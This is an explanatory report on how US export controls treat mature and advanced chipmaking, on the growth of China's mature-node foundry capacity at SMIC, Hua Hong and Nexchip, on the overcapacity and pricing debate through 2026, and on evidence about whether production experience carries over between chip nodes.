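# China's mature-node chip expansion and its effect on advanced chipmaking

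## Mature chips, advanced chips and where export controls divide them

A semiconductor chip is a piece of silicon that carries tiny electronic switches (transistors) and the wiring between them. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted China's access to the machines that make the most advanced chips. Over the same period, Chinese companies have built many factories for older kinds of chips, which the restrictions mostly don't cover. How much the restrictions can achieve depends partly on whether making older chips also helps China make advanced ones.

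### From wafer to chip

Chips start as a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon, 300mm across in newer factories and often 200mm in older ones. A chip factory, or fab, builds hundreds of identical chips on the disc at once, one layer at a time. For each layer, one machine lays down a film and another coats it with a light-sensitive resist. A lithography machine, or scanner, then shines light through a mask to print the layer's pattern in the resist. Etching machines cut away whatever the resist leaves bare. Other machines heat, polish and wash the wafer, check it for faults, and implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts. The cycle repeats dozens of times, which can take two or three months in total, before a saw cuts the wafer into separate chips.

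Yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, largely determines what a chip costs. A wafer costs about the same to process whether 45% or 90% of its chips work, so each working chip costs twice as much at the lower yield. Small losses compound over the many steps of a process. If a process has 500 steps and each ruins one chip in a thousand, about 61% of the chips survive (0.999 to the power of 500). If each step ruins only one chip in ten thousand, the yield rises to 95%. Much of the work of running a fab is finding and fixing the causes of losses this small.

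A foundry is a company that manufactures chips designed by others. Taiwan's TSMC is the world's largest, and SMIC (Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation) is China's largest. Nvidia and AMD design chips but own no fabs, while "integrated device manufacturers" such as Intel both design and manufacture chips. Integrated manufacturers hold most of the world's capacity for older chips, but in China foundries held roughly 60% in 2023, according to Paul Triolo's *Legacy Chip Overcapacity in China*, an essay published by the Washington think tank CSIS.

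A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing named after a length, such as 90nm, 28nm or 7nm (a nanometre, nm, is a billionth of a metre). Smaller numbers mean newer processes, which fit more transistors into the same area. The length once matched a real dimension of the transistor but no longer measures any one feature, which makes regulations based on it awkward to write. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security runs most US export controls. When a commenter on its first rule on chipmaking equipment objected that "technology node" had no consistent technical meaning, the bureau agreed. Its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) tied the term to a chart in a 2016 industry roadmap.

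Chips made with older processes manage power, handle radio signals and digitise sensor readings in cars, drones, factory machines, medical devices and the electricity grid. Chipmakers use the newest processes for processors in phones and data centres, including the ones that train AI models, where speed and low power consumption justify the price. A phone needs an advanced processor as well as a handful of cheap chips made with older processes to charge the battery and run the radio.

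### Why the line falls near 28nm

Just past 28nm, chipmakers had to change both the shape of the transistor and the way they print it.

At 28nm the transistor is still flat. Current runs through a channel in the surface of the silicon, and a gate on top switches it on and off. If the channel is short enough, current leaks underneath the gate even when the transistor is off. Chipmakers responded with the FinFET, in which the channel is a thin upright fin and the gate wraps around three sides of it. Intel adopted FinFETs at 22nm, while TSMC and Samsung made one more flat generation at 20nm before changing at 16nm and 14nm respectively. A few 22nm processes are also flat, some of them refinements of 28nm, so the boundary between flat transistors and FinFETs is approximate.

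The printing problem comes from the wavelength of light. The machine that matters here is the immersion scanner, a deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machine that prints through a film of water. Its limit follows from a standard formula:

half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA

The smallest half-pitch a scanner can print, meaning half the distance from one line to the next, is k₁λ/NA. λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the lens can use, and k₁ stands for everything else in the process and cannot go below 0.25 for a single exposure. An immersion scanner has 193nm light and a numerical aperture of 1.35, so its theoretical limit is about 36nm. In practice the limit is nearer 40nm, or one line every 80nm. TSMC's tightest 28nm wiring repeats about every 90nm, so this scanner can print it in one exposure. TSMC's 20nm wiring repeats about every 64nm and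 its 7nm wiring about every 40nm, which are both too close together for a single exposure.

Chipmakers can make features smaller than one exposure allows by printing a layer in several passes, a technique called multiple patterning. A 28nm process needs little of it, but a 7nm process on immersion scanners needs a great deal. Every extra pass takes time, requires more deposition and etching, and adds another chance for the patterns to be misaligned, so it tends to reduce yield. The alternative is a scanner that uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5nm. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, and the Dutch government has kept them out of China.

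Chips at 28nm and above differ in kind from chips at smaller nodes, but the same immersion scanner can print layers for both. It can print a 28nm layer in a single pass and a 7nm layer in several.

American export rules set their own threshold at a slightly more advanced level. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the threshold for logic chips, which do the computing, is a FinFET or later design at 16nm or 14nm and below. The memory thresholds are a half-pitch of 18nm or less for DRAM, a computer's working memory, and 128 layers or more for NAND flash, which stores data.

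### Competing definitions of "mature"

A 7nm processor is indisputably advanced and a 180nm power chip is not, but the boundary between mature and advanced chips is less clear. CSIS defines mature chips as 28nm and above, a threshold it traces to the Commerce Department's usage under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party used three classes in an October 2025 report on chipmaking equipment. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR, 2024) treated "foundational", "legacy" and "mature node" as names for the same category when it opened a trade investigation into Chinese chips, and did not specify a threshold in nanometres.

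| Source | Classes of logic chip | Where a 28nm logic chip goes | Memory chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Mature at 28nm and above | Mature | Usually left out |
| House Select Committee on the CCP | Advanced at or below 16/14nm; foundational above that and up to 40nm; legacy above 40nm | Foundational | Advanced or legacy, with no middle class |
| Bureau of Industry and Security | Advanced if the transistors are not flat, or at 16/14nm and below; "legacy" for older nodes | Legacy | Advanced above set thresholds |

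Chips are usually called mature at 28nm and above, a threshold taken from the subsidy programme, while logic chips are called advanced at 16/14nm and below, a threshold taken from the export rules. Chips with planar transistors at 20nm and 22nm fit neither definition.

Any figure for China's capacity depends on which nodes, chip types, fabs and wafer sizes are counted, and how. CSIS estimated in about 2024 that Chinese companies had around 27% of world production at 28–65nm and around 20% at 90–180nm. Counting only "legacy" chips in the committee's sense excludes the 28nm and 40nm lines, which are part of the band where China's share is higher. Those lines are also the ones with immersion scanners, so the count omits the fabs whose equipment could be used to make advanced chips. The figure also changes if it includes memory or foreign-owned fabs in China, or if it treats 200mm and 300mm wafers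 alike, although the larger has 2.25 times the area. Triolo's main objection to such totals is that even a careful one for a single node combines power chips, radio chips and display drivers, which cannot substitute for one another.

### Limits on companies, on fabs and on countries

US equipment controls have three kinds of target. Some apply to companies on the Entity List, the US list of organisations to which exports of controlled items need a licence. Some apply to any fab in China that makes advanced chips, whether or not its owner is listed. Others restrict a product for every buyer in China.

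Limits on named companies came first. The Commerce Department added SMIC to the Entity List in December 2020, but on lenient terms. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, the department presumed denial only for license applications covering machines "uniquely required" to make chips at 10nm and below, and reviewed applications for all other equipment case by case.

The October 2022 controls added limits on advanced-chip fabs and on China as a whole. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), exporters need a licence for any item within US jurisdiction, even a spare part, if they know it is going to a Chinese fab that makes advanced chips. The bureau refuses by default if the fab is Chinese-owned. Americans also need a licence to service machines in such a fab, even machines that no American company built. The rule also required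 a licence to export a short list of specialised equipment to any buyer in China.

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security added more etching, deposition and cleaning machines to the country-wide list, along with two classes of immersion scanner. It classified the scanners by overlay, which is how accurately a machine lines up one pattern on top of another. Multiple patterning depends heavily on overlay. One class has an overlay error of 1.5nm or less, and the other has an error between 1.5nm and 2.4nm. ASML ships its scanners from the Netherlands, so the US listing had little effect by itself. The Dutch government restricted exports of ASML's more accurate models to all of China in late 2023. For the less accurate class, the bureau claimed authority over foreign-made machines with any American content, but only if they were intended for advanced-chip production and the exporting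 country had no equivalent control.

The latest of the three rounds came in December 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) announced controls on 24 more types of equipment and put 140 more organisations on the Entity List, including fabs and Chinese toolmakers (companies that make chip manufacturing equipment). The accompanying rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), extended US authority over goods that foreign companies make with American technology. It did so in two ways:

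- For China as a whole, it covers the specialised equipment on the country-wide list.
- For certain named companies, it covers more ordinary equipment too. Mondaq, a legal news site, counted 16 of them. The bureau presumes that American tools helped make every chip, so a foreign machine with a single chip inside is suspect.

Exports from allied countries are mostly exempt from both US controls. The House Select Committee on the CCP counted 33 exempt countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, which have their own controls. These allied controls are close to the American ones in what they ban for China as a whole, but fall well short in what they restrict for named companies.

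### What a mature fab could still buy

As of October 2025, a Chinese fab that made only mature chips, and whose owner was not on any export-control list, could buy most of its foreign equipment without a licence. The bureau intended this. Suppliers had pointed out that one of the 2022 controls covered a type of metal-deposition machine widely used at 65nm, and the bureau dropped that control a year later. In other controls, it changed "capable of" to "designed for", so that a machine built for older chips would not need a licence just because it could also make more advanced ones.

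The controls still allowed many chipmaking tools to be sold to China. The House Select Committee on the CCP describes much of this equipment, including etching and deposition machines, as "node-agnostic", meaning that it works as well in an advanced fab as in a mature one. ASML's NXT:1980i, an older immersion scanner, was also available to fabs outside the restricted group, although SMIC and others can use it to make 7nm chips. In their 2024 financial years, the five largest toolmakers (Applied Materials, ASML, KLA, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron) earned $38 billion of revenue from China, 39% of their combined total.

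The limits on fabs also apply building by building. A company with a mature fab and an advanced fab on one site can therefore face a near-ban at the advanced fab while the mature one trades normally, unless the company is on the Entity List. Moving a machine from the mature fab to the advanced one would need a US licence. One commenter told the Bureau of Industry and Security that it could not police such moves. The bureau conceded that transfers inside China were a concern and pointed to the suppliers' engineers, who usually work on site and would presumably notice.

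Being on the Entity List did not stop SMIC from buying American equipment. Its suppliers need a licence to sell it equipment for its oldest lines as well as its newest, but for years they mostly got one. One toolmaker filed 196 applications for SMIC and its affiliates between January 2021 and December 2024. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that the bureau had approved 110 and denied 22, with the rest pending or returned without a decision. The committee thinks the approvals were very likely not for advanced equipment, though its data did not identify the machines.

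One Bureau of Industry and Security rule covers mature and advanced chipmaking alike. It requires a licence to export listed parts and equipment to Chinese companies that build chipmaking machines. Several suppliers asked for an exemption for machines that make older chips. The bureau declined, saying that many such machines would serve advanced production equally well, and invited the suppliers to name any that only mature fabs use.

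### Four ways mature production could help

The controls leave Chinese companies largely free to make mature chips but are meant to keep them from making advanced ones. How much does making mature chips help these companies make advanced ones? Such help, or spillover, could come through skill, shared equipment, domestic tools or cash.

Experience at mature fabs helps advanced chipmaking only if engineers who have spent years on 28nm lines reach usable yields at 7nm sooner or more cheaply than they otherwise would. Shared equipment helps only if advanced fabs use machines that China could import because mature fabs were the stated buyers. Domestic tools count as a benefit only if orders and trials at mature fabs improved them enough for use on advanced lines. Mature chips help finance advanced ones only if they earn more than their own fabs spend and the surplus pays for advanced capacity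 that the Chinese state would not have funded anyway.

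## How fast China's mature-node capacity grew, and why

Chinese factories made 108.72 billion chips in 2015 and 484.28 billion in 2025, according to Wang's *China's chip output jumps nearly 350% in a decade as semiconductor supply* (2026). Output therefore grew by an average of about 16% a year, and most of that decade came before the October 2022 controls. Chip counts are a crude measure, though, because a tiny power chip counts the same as a phone processor. Foundries measure their capacity in wafers per month.

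### SMIC, Hua Hong and Nexchip

SMIC reports its capacity in 200mm equivalents, so each 300mm wafer counts as 2.25 wafers. The first five figures below come from its quarterly results, and the last comes from 凤凰网财经's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026), a Chinese news report on SMIC's latest quarter.

| Quarter | SMIC's capacity (200mm-equivalent wafers a month) |
|---|---|
| Q4 2020 | 521,000 |
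| Q4 2021 | 621,000 |
| Q4 2022 | 714,000 |
| Q4 2023 | 806,000 |
| Q4 2024 | 948,000 |
| Q3 2026 | 1,117,000 |

These totals include SMIC's advanced lines. SMIC does not publish its capacity or sales by node, as Ebrahimi pointed out in *Chinese Mature Node Overcapacity* (2024), a paper for the French think tank Ifri.

Much of the new capacity is at four SMIC 300mm sites. Liang, in *China's 28nm foundry capacity to hit 31% by 2027 as SMIC, HLMC*, lists them as Beijing, Shenzhen, Lingang (part of Shanghai) and Xiqing (part of Tianjin). SMIC announced the Beijing project in July 2020, Shenzhen in March 2021, Lingang in September 2021 and Xiqing in August 2022. It said all four would make chips at 28nm and above, and planned 40,000 wafers a month at Shenzhen and 100,000 at each of the others. Together, that is equivalent to 765,000 200mm wafers a month, more than SMIC's entire capacity at the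 end of 2022. SMIC's total has grown by about 400,000 since then, so the four sites were probably still well short of their planned size in late 2026.

Hua Hong (华虹宏力), the second-largest Chinese foundry, makes microcontrollers, flash memory and power chips. For the third quarter of 2026, it reported a capacity of 636,000 200mm-equivalent wafers a month, 17% more than a year earlier (华虹宏力, 2026). Hua Hong bought a sister company, Huali, in September 2026, but it restated the earlier figure to include Huali, so the increase is new capacity. The company now has three 200mm fabs and one 300mm fab in Shanghai and two 300mm fabs in Wuxi, where it is building a third line.

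Nexchip, a smaller foundry in the inland city of Hefei, mostly makes image sensors and the chips that drive displays. *NexChip, Silan and Hua Hong Step Up Efforts in Advancing Mature-Node Foundry* (2026), by the Taiwanese market-research firm TrendForce, reports that Nexchip is adding capacity and finished developing a 28nm process in March 2026.

### China's share of world capacity

Three forecasts of China's share, made in different years, seem to show it rising faster than analysts expected.

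In October 2023, TrendForce's *China's Share in Mature Process Capacity Predicted to Hit 29% in 2023* (2023) put China at 29% of mature foundry capacity and forecast 33% by 2027, with Taiwan falling from 49% to 42%. Liang's 2025 article forecast that China would have 31% of 28nm foundry capacity by 2027. That forecast is based on Chinese 300mm mature capacity growing 26.8% a year from 2024 to 2027, enough to double it in three years. A copy of the article on LunarCrush, a social-media site, attributes the growth rate to the research firm Omdia. The newest figures come from the president of SEMI China, the Chinese arm of the trade association of chip-equipment suppliers, who gave them at a trade fair in March 2026. Reuters reported them in a story that Inside Retail Asia ran as *How will China's chip growth reshape global retail supply chains* (2026).

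| Forecaster | Capacity counted | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| TrendForce, 2023 | Foundries, 28nm and above | 29% in 2023, 33% by 2027 |
| Omdia, 2025 | Foundries, 28nm | 31% by 2027 |
| SEMI China, 2026 | All makers, 22nm to 40nm | 37% in 2026, 42% by 2028 |

SEMI China's 37% figure for 2026 is higher than both forecasts for 2027, but it covers a different set of fabs. It excludes the 90nm and 180nm lines, where China's share is lower, and may include the fabs that Taiwan's TSMC and UMC own in China.

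Growth rates are a little easier to compare than levels. A rise in China's share from 29% to 33% in four years requires Chinese capacity to grow about 5% a year faster than everyone else's. A rise from 37% to 42% in two years requires it to grow about 11% a year faster. Some of that difference could come from which nodes are counted, since Chinese foundries have built most heavily between 28nm and 40nm. But an acceleration would fit with TrendForce's *Capacity Cuts and Surging Demand for AI Power ICs Set Stage for* (2026), which attributes nearly 70% of the 300mm mature capacity being added worldwide to Chinese foundries.

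China has a smaller share of the older 200mm fabs. TrendForce reported a SEMI forecast that China would reach 22% of world 200mm capacity, or 1.7 million wafers a month, by 2026. That would still be the largest share of any country.

### Whether export controls caused the build-out

A common explanation is that US export controls caused this expansion by shutting Chinese companies out of advanced chips, which left them only mature chips to invest in. If so, any help that mature fabs give to advanced ones is partly a side effect of the controls.

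In March 2023, SEMI forecast that the US controls would lead China to keep government investment on mature technology. Triolo, in an essay for CSIS, argues more cautiously that the controls sped up an expansion that already had commercial reasons behind it. In his account, they did this partly by stopping SMIC from concentrating on advanced nodes, and partly by prompting the government to push Chinese companies towards domestic suppliers.

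SMIC announced all four of its big mature sites before October 2022, so that month's export controls can't have caused those decisions, although they may have affected how quickly SMIC carried them out. But SMIC itself faced restrictions earlier. It had no access to EUV scanners, and it went on the Entity List in December 2020, after it announced its Beijing project but before it announced Shenzhen, Lingang and Xiqing. These restrictions could have turned money towards mature chips in 2021, well before there were any limits on China as a whole.

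The October 2022 controls probably did not set off the expansion, because it did not speed up much afterwards. SMIC increased its monthly capacity by about 97,000 wafers per year in 2021 and 2022, and has increased it by about 107,000 per year since, which is slower growth in percentage terms.

SEMI's forecasts hardly changed either. An earlier one had China's share of all 300mm capacity rising from 19% in 2021 to 23% in 2025, partly because of growing government investment. The March 2023 forecast, in which SEMI blamed the controls, had it rising slightly more slowly, from 22% in 2022 to 25% in 2026. But these totals include memory and advanced logic, so they would miss a shift from advanced lines to mature ones if the total stayed the same.

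Nexchip is a useful comparison because it expanded its mature-node capacity without ever having an advanced-node programme. The money for its fabs therefore can't have been diverted from advanced nodes within the company and must have come from elsewhere. The state funds behind such companies could have moved money from advanced nodes to mature ones, but a single foundry's accounts wouldn't show that.

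### State money, the 2021 shortage and Chinese customers

According to Ebrahimi, the "Big Fund", a central-government investment company for the chip industry, raised 139 billion yuan (about $20 billion) and invested it between 2014 and 2018. A second fund, set up in 2019, had announced another 79 billion yuan of investments by March 2022. About 65% of the two funds' money went to manufacturing. In 2020, the State Council also exempted new chip projects from corporate income tax for five years and halved the rate after that.

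City governments also invested their own money. SMIC's agreements let Shanghai's government take up to 25% of the Lingang company and Shenzhen's government take up to 23% of the Shenzhen company. Hefei's government founded Nexchip in 2015 with the Taiwanese chipmaker Powerchip. When Hua Hong agreed to build its second Wuxi fab in January 2023, the second Big Fund took 29% of the venture and the city of Wuxi took 20%.

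This public money matters more for mature chips than for advanced ones. As Ebrahimi explains, most mature fabs run on machines their owners paid off years ago. Margins are thin, and a new fab has to earn back the price of its machines while competing with these older fabs, so a private owner rarely has a good reason to build one. Public money can explain why China kept building when foundries elsewhere added much less.

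The chip shortage of 2021 gave chipmakers everywhere a reason to add capacity. Carmakers cancelled chip orders when the pandemic began, then couldn't regain their place in the queue when car sales recovered. A winter storm stopped fabs in Texas, a fire damaged a Renesas fab in Japan, and TSMC cut production during a drought in Taiwan. Ebrahimi cites an estimate that the shortage cost the car industry $210 billion. SMIC announced two of its four sites in 2021. But the shortage was worldwide and ended by 2023, so it doesn't explain why the later growth was so concentrated in China.

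Demand inside China has lasted longer. China made up 47% of SMIC's sales in 2017, 59% in 2018 and 80% in 2023, according to Ebrahimi. The share reached 90.8% in the third quarter of 2026 (Ma, 2026, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). At first the growth came from home electronics and connected devices, which rose from just over a third of SMIC's sales in 2017 to nearly half in 2022. More recently it has come from factories and cars, whose share of SMIC's wafer revenue rose from 11.9% to 19.3% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to 凤凰网财经.

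Export controls probably influenced Chinese chip buyers more than they influenced SMIC's investment plans. A Chinese company that has watched others lose their American suppliers has a reason to buy at home, even if a foreign chip is better. China's share of SMIC's sales rose by ten percentage points in 2022, its largest jump since 2018. According to Triolo, Beijing also issued purchasing rules in December 2023 that favour domestic processors in government computers, and told state-owned companies to work towards using only domestic technology suppliers by 2027. But China's share of SMIC's sales was already rising in 2018, two years before SMIC was put on the Entity List, so the controls can't be the whole explanation.

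The controls encouraged mature-node expansion, but they also threatened to delay some fabs. In 2023, TrendForce's *Despite Export Ban on Equipment, China's Semiconductor Expansion in Mature Processes Remains* warned that SMIC might have to delay its Beijing and Shanghai fabs while its suppliers waited for permission to ship. Lithography was the main worry, since Chinese companies could supply much of the deposition equipment. Evertiq, an electronics news site that carried the same analysis, said that reviews could hold up expansion at 40nm and 28nm in particular, the mature nodes closest to advanced chipmaking, although TrendForce expected the overall pace to stay strong.

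Separating these causes properly would require unpublished data, most usefully SMIC's capital spending by node for each year since 2019. If the controls diverted money, advanced spending should have fallen below plan just as mature spending rose above it. If both rose together, diversion is a poor explanation. The terms of the local-government deals would also help, because a city that agreed in 2020 to fund a fab for its own reasons was not reacting to a rule made in 2022. For demand, researchers could check whether Chinese buyers who feared sanctions switched to domestic foundries sooner than those who had little to fear.

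Without that data, the best guess is that public money and local demand would have driven the build-out anyway, and that export controls made it somewhat larger by pushing more Chinese customers to SMIC.

### The overcapacity dispute

By 2024, many people in Washington and Brussels expected China to make far more mature chips than it needed and export the surplus at prices nobody else could match, as it had done with solar panels.

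*China's IC Market Flooding*, by Hutcheson of the analysis firm TechInsights, estimated that China's build-up since 2018 had given it enough capacity to meet almost 100% of demand for mature chips. Mature fabs around the world were running at well below 80% of capacity. Average chip prices in China fell by more than 10% in 2024, and some Chinese companies went bankrupt. Hutcheson compared this to the 1980s, when subsidised Japanese memory-chip makers drove most American and European producers out of the business. Fabs that close in such a glut don't reopen even if prices later recover.

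Triolo thought the solar comparison was wrong. Different kinds of mature chip aren't interchangeable the way solar panels are. Foundries also make chips to order, so a foundry with too few orders doesn't pile up unsold chips as a panel factory might. Some spare capacity is useful because fabs burn down and machines break, and Triolo reported that some in the industry want about 15–20% more capacity than demand requires. A mature chip is also usually a small part of the cost of a car or a washing machine, so lower chip prices don't raise demand much.

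Triolo also based his case on demand. An unpublished industry study he had seen estimated that Chinese fabs could cover about 37% of domestic demand in 2020 and around 90% by 2030, if companies completed every fab they had announced. By that estimate, China would still import some chips in 2030. But the 90% is a total across chip types, so China could have a surplus of display drivers and a shortage of car chips in the same year.

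Triolo also argued that subsidies weren't distorting prices, because SMIC's and Hua Hong's margins looked similar to other foundries'. But similar margins don't rule out distortion, since a foundry could use its subsidies to cut prices and still have ordinary margins.

In a paper for Ifri, Ebrahimi agreed that there would be no direct flood of Chinese chips, but still expected trouble for Western companies. As Chinese foundries served more of the Chinese market, they would push out foreign chips. The foreign companies would then have to sell those chips elsewhere, mostly at home, and prices would fall worldwide. On this view, a European chipmaker could lose a lot of money to Chinese competition even if no Chinese chips reached Europe, so tariffs on those chips wouldn't help it much.

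Ebrahimi also doubted that Chinese chipmakers could build fast enough to cause a glut, but the figures behind that doubt are hard to believe. The paper puts the combined capital spending of 17 Chinese chipmakers at $1.7 billion in 2023, when SMIC alone reported about $7.5 billion. The claim that China was underinvesting depends on the paper's figure, though the displacement argument doesn't.

### Full fabs and rising prices in 2025 and 2026

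Since mid-2025, mature fabs have filled up and prices have risen. This began in Chinese 200mm fabs, according to TrendForce's *Rising AI-Driven Demand for Power ICs and Capacity Cuts Fuels Potential 8-Inch* (2026). AI servers need many power-management chips, and foundries make most of those on 200mm wafers. Chinese customers were also moving orders to domestic foundries. TrendForce reported that in late 2025 SMIC raised its 200mm prices by about 10% for BCD, a process that puts power, analogue and digital circuits on one chip.

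Meanwhile, the biggest foundries were leaving the 200mm business. TSMC began winding down its 200mm production in 2025 and plans to close some fabs by 2027. Samsung is cutting faster. TrendForce expected global 200mm capacity to shrink by 2.4% in 2026, despite small additions at SMIC and elsewhere. *Foundry 2.0* (Zeng, 2026), an analysis for the research firm IDC, forecast a drop of about 3% and an end to the post-pandemic price war.

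| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| World 200mm capacity, change on the year | −0.3% | −2.4% |
| Average use of 200mm fabs worldwide | 75–80% | 85–90% |

*TrendForce's estimates, January 2026.*

Price rises then spread to other fabs. Average foundry prices rose by 5–15% in the first half of 2026, according to TrendForce's *AI Component Capacity Squeeze and Foundry Output Cuts to Extend Mature-Node Price* (2026). The 300mm mature lines recovered more slowly, but by summer prices for some of their processes were rising by 5–10%. TSMC has told some customers that it will charge more for mature nodes from January 2027, according to Taiwanese reports cited in TechNode's *TSMC to raise mature-node foundry prices starting January 2027* (2026). In September, 财联社's *多家晶圆代工厂，酝酿涨价* (2026) cited a report that Powerchip wanted to raise prices by 40%.

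The Chinese foundries benefited from this despite all their new capacity. SMIC ran at 97.3% of capacity in the third quarter of 2026, and its revenue per wafer was about 11% higher than a year earlier, partly because it sold more expensive kinds of chips. Hua Hong ran at 102.9%, which is possible because utilisation is output divided by estimated capacity. Its average price per wafer rose 8.4%, according to 中财网's *华虹宏力量价齐升超预期 12英寸扩产加速兑现* (2026). Hsiao (2026) concluded in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one* that the foundries had shown they could fill their fabs, raise prices and make money on mature chips, mostly by selling to Chinese customers.

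The predicted flood of Chinese chips had not come by late 2026. Hutcheson described a real slump but mistook it for the start of a permanent one. Ebrahimi was right that Chinese foundries would sell a growing share of their output at home, but the expected fall in world prices had not happened, because AI servers created new demand and the largest foreign foundries cut supply. TrendForce says leading foundries such as TSMC and Samsung made those cuts to shift resources to advanced chips and packaging, which are more profitable. Cheap Chinese competition may have made that choice easier, but there is no good way to tell how much.

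Triolo's point about different kinds of chips has held up best. *中芯国际(688981)2026年三季度业绩点评* (付 and 王, 2026), a brokers' note, reports that SMIC's managers expect tight supply overall in 2027, with firm or rising prices for AI-related, car and industrial chips. The managers see no basis for raising prices on chips for phones and cheap consumer electronics, where demand is still weak. The same foundry can therefore lack capacity for some products while having too few orders for others.

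But Triolo somewhat overstated how hard it is for foundries to change what they make. Taiwanese foundries have moved production from display drivers and image sensors to power chips, and SMIC has moved capacity from phone chips to BCD and specialised memory. Total capacity figures are therefore a bit more informative than Triolo allowed, because foundries can convert spare lines from one product to another, given time and a customer willing to test the new chips.

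None of this shows what would happen if AI spending fell. In mid-2026, customers were already asking foundries to delay price rises because expensive memory was hurting sales of phones and laptops. Fabs take years to plan and build, so Chinese companies will keep opening new ones for some time whatever happens to demand. A slump in 2027 or 2028 would hit an industry with far more Chinese capacity than it had in 2024, and would test Hutcheson's warning much better than a boom would.

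## Whether production experience lowers costs at newer nodes

The unit cost of a chip falls as its maker produces more of it, an effect economists call learning-by-doing. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) reports that as much as 90% of a new memory chip's early output can be faulty, and that the failure rate can fall below 10% as the maker gains experience. Years of practice at 28nm would help a Chinese foundry at 7nm only if some of what it learns carries over.

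### The learning curve

The standard formula makes unit cost proportional to experience raised to a power:

cost = A × H^γ

H is experience, in the simplest case the number of wafers a company has made so far. A stands for everything else that affects cost, such as wages. The exponent γ (gamma) is negative if experience lowers cost. Doubling H multiplies cost by 2^γ, which gives the learning rate, the percentage by which unit cost falls each time accumulated experience doubles:

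learning rate = 1 − 2^γ

If γ is −0.36, 2^γ is about 0.78, so each doubling of cumulative production cuts cost by about 22%. Most of the savings come early, because going from 1 to 2 million wafers saves the same percentage as going from 10 to 20 million.

For years the industry's rule of thumb was a learning rate of 28%. Irwin and Klenow traced it to a US government calculation from the 1970s that compared average chip prices with total output, using data from a Morgan Stanley newsletter. But prices can fall for reasons other than learning. When rivals start selling a new chip, for example, its first maker has to accept a thinner margin even if its costs haven't changed. Chipmakers rarely publish what a particular chip costs to make, so economists have to estimate costs from prices and allow for such changes in margins.

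Researchers also have to decide what counts as experience. A foundry's earlier wafers at the same node clearly count, but its wafers at other nodes and other companies' wafers may count less or not at all. The weight given to other nodes matters most for China because its expansion is at mature nodes.

### Memory chips from 1974 to 1992

Americans had a similar argument about Japan in the 1980s. Many in the US industry and government called DRAM memory a "technology driver", meaning that experience making it lowered the cost of later memory chips and of other chips. If so, a Japanese subsidy for one generation of DRAM could give Japan a lasting lead. Sceptics replied that each new chip needs a different process and different masks, so most of the learning does not carry over.

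Irwin and Klenow tested whether experience making one generation of memory chips lowers costs for the next, using quarterly shipments by 32 companies between 1974 and 1992. The data covered seven generations of DRAM, from chips that stored about 4,000 bits (4K) to those that stored about 16 million (16M). They inferred each company's cost from the market price, its market share and an estimate of how strongly buyers respond to price. With their baseline estimate, a company with 18% of the market had a cost equal to 90% of the price, while a company with a smaller share had a cost closer to the price. This cost is net of the future savings a company expects from the added production experience, because those savings give it a reason to charge a lower price now.

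The learning rate averaged about 20%. A company learned about three times as much from making one more chip as from another company making one, whether or not that company was in the same country. Japanese companies learned no faster than the rest.

Irwin and Klenow then added output of the previous generation to each company's experience and estimated how much weight it should get. They could do this for seven products, because they treated a 5-volt version of the 16K chip separately. Experience with 4K chips clearly helped with 16K chips, and experience with 256K chips helped with 1M chips. For the 64K chip, the estimated weight was nearly as large as for the 16K chip but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. For the other four products, the effect was practically zero. Newcomers' success also suggests that experience with older generations was not essential. Seven companies entered the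 DRAM business at the 64K generation, while five experienced ones left.

*Learning by Doing and Spillovers* (Gruber, 1998) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about another type of memory, EPROMs, which keep their data without power and can be erased with ultraviolet light. It found carry-over between generations to be "pervasive" and suggested that this could explain why Intel stayed ahead in EPROMs for several generations. Better research or closer ties to customers could also explain Intel's long lead, so the lead by itself is weak evidence of carry-over.

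These studies disagree about whether experience carries over between chip generations, even though both cover memory chips from roughly the same era, so they are a poor basis for predicting what happens when a foundry moves from 28nm logic chips to 7nm ones. They agree that companies learn mostly from their own output, and about as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones.

### Foundry orders from 2004 to 2019

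The best evidence on foundries comes from *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026). It uses survey data from the Global Semiconductor Alliance, a trade body whose members design chips and pay foundries to make them. Every quarter, the alliance asks its members what they ordered, what they paid and which country the foundry was in. The paper's 17,089 responses, from 2004 to 2019, cover about a fifth of the wafers that foundries made for such customers worldwide. Taiwan made 56% of the wafers in the sample and China 10%.

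Like Irwin and Klenow, the team inferred costs from prices. They first estimated how readily customers switch between suppliers, which determines how far a foundry can raise its price above its cost. They also accounted for foundries charging less to gain experience. In the model, Taiwanese prices would typically have been about 9% higher, and Chinese prices about 5% higher, if the foundries had ignored the value of learning. The team then compared the estimated costs with production experience, after adjusting for local wages, chip complexity and lasting differences between countries, nodes and quarters.

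In their preferred version, a country's experience at a node has three parts, plus a constant of 1 that makes almost no difference once production is under way:

experience = own output at the node + 0.18 × own output at other nodes + 0.14 × other countries' output at the node

The exponent γ is −0.36. A foundry's own wafers at the node are the most useful, and each is worth between five and six of its wafers at other nodes or about seven foreign wafers at the same node. The estimated learning rate depends heavily on which parts the team included:

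| What counts as experience | Learning rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Own output at the node | 4.49% | 3.61–5.37% |
| Own output at all nodes | 12.42% | 6.32–18.13% |
| Own output at all nodes, and other countries' output at the same node | 22.32% | 16.35–27.86% |

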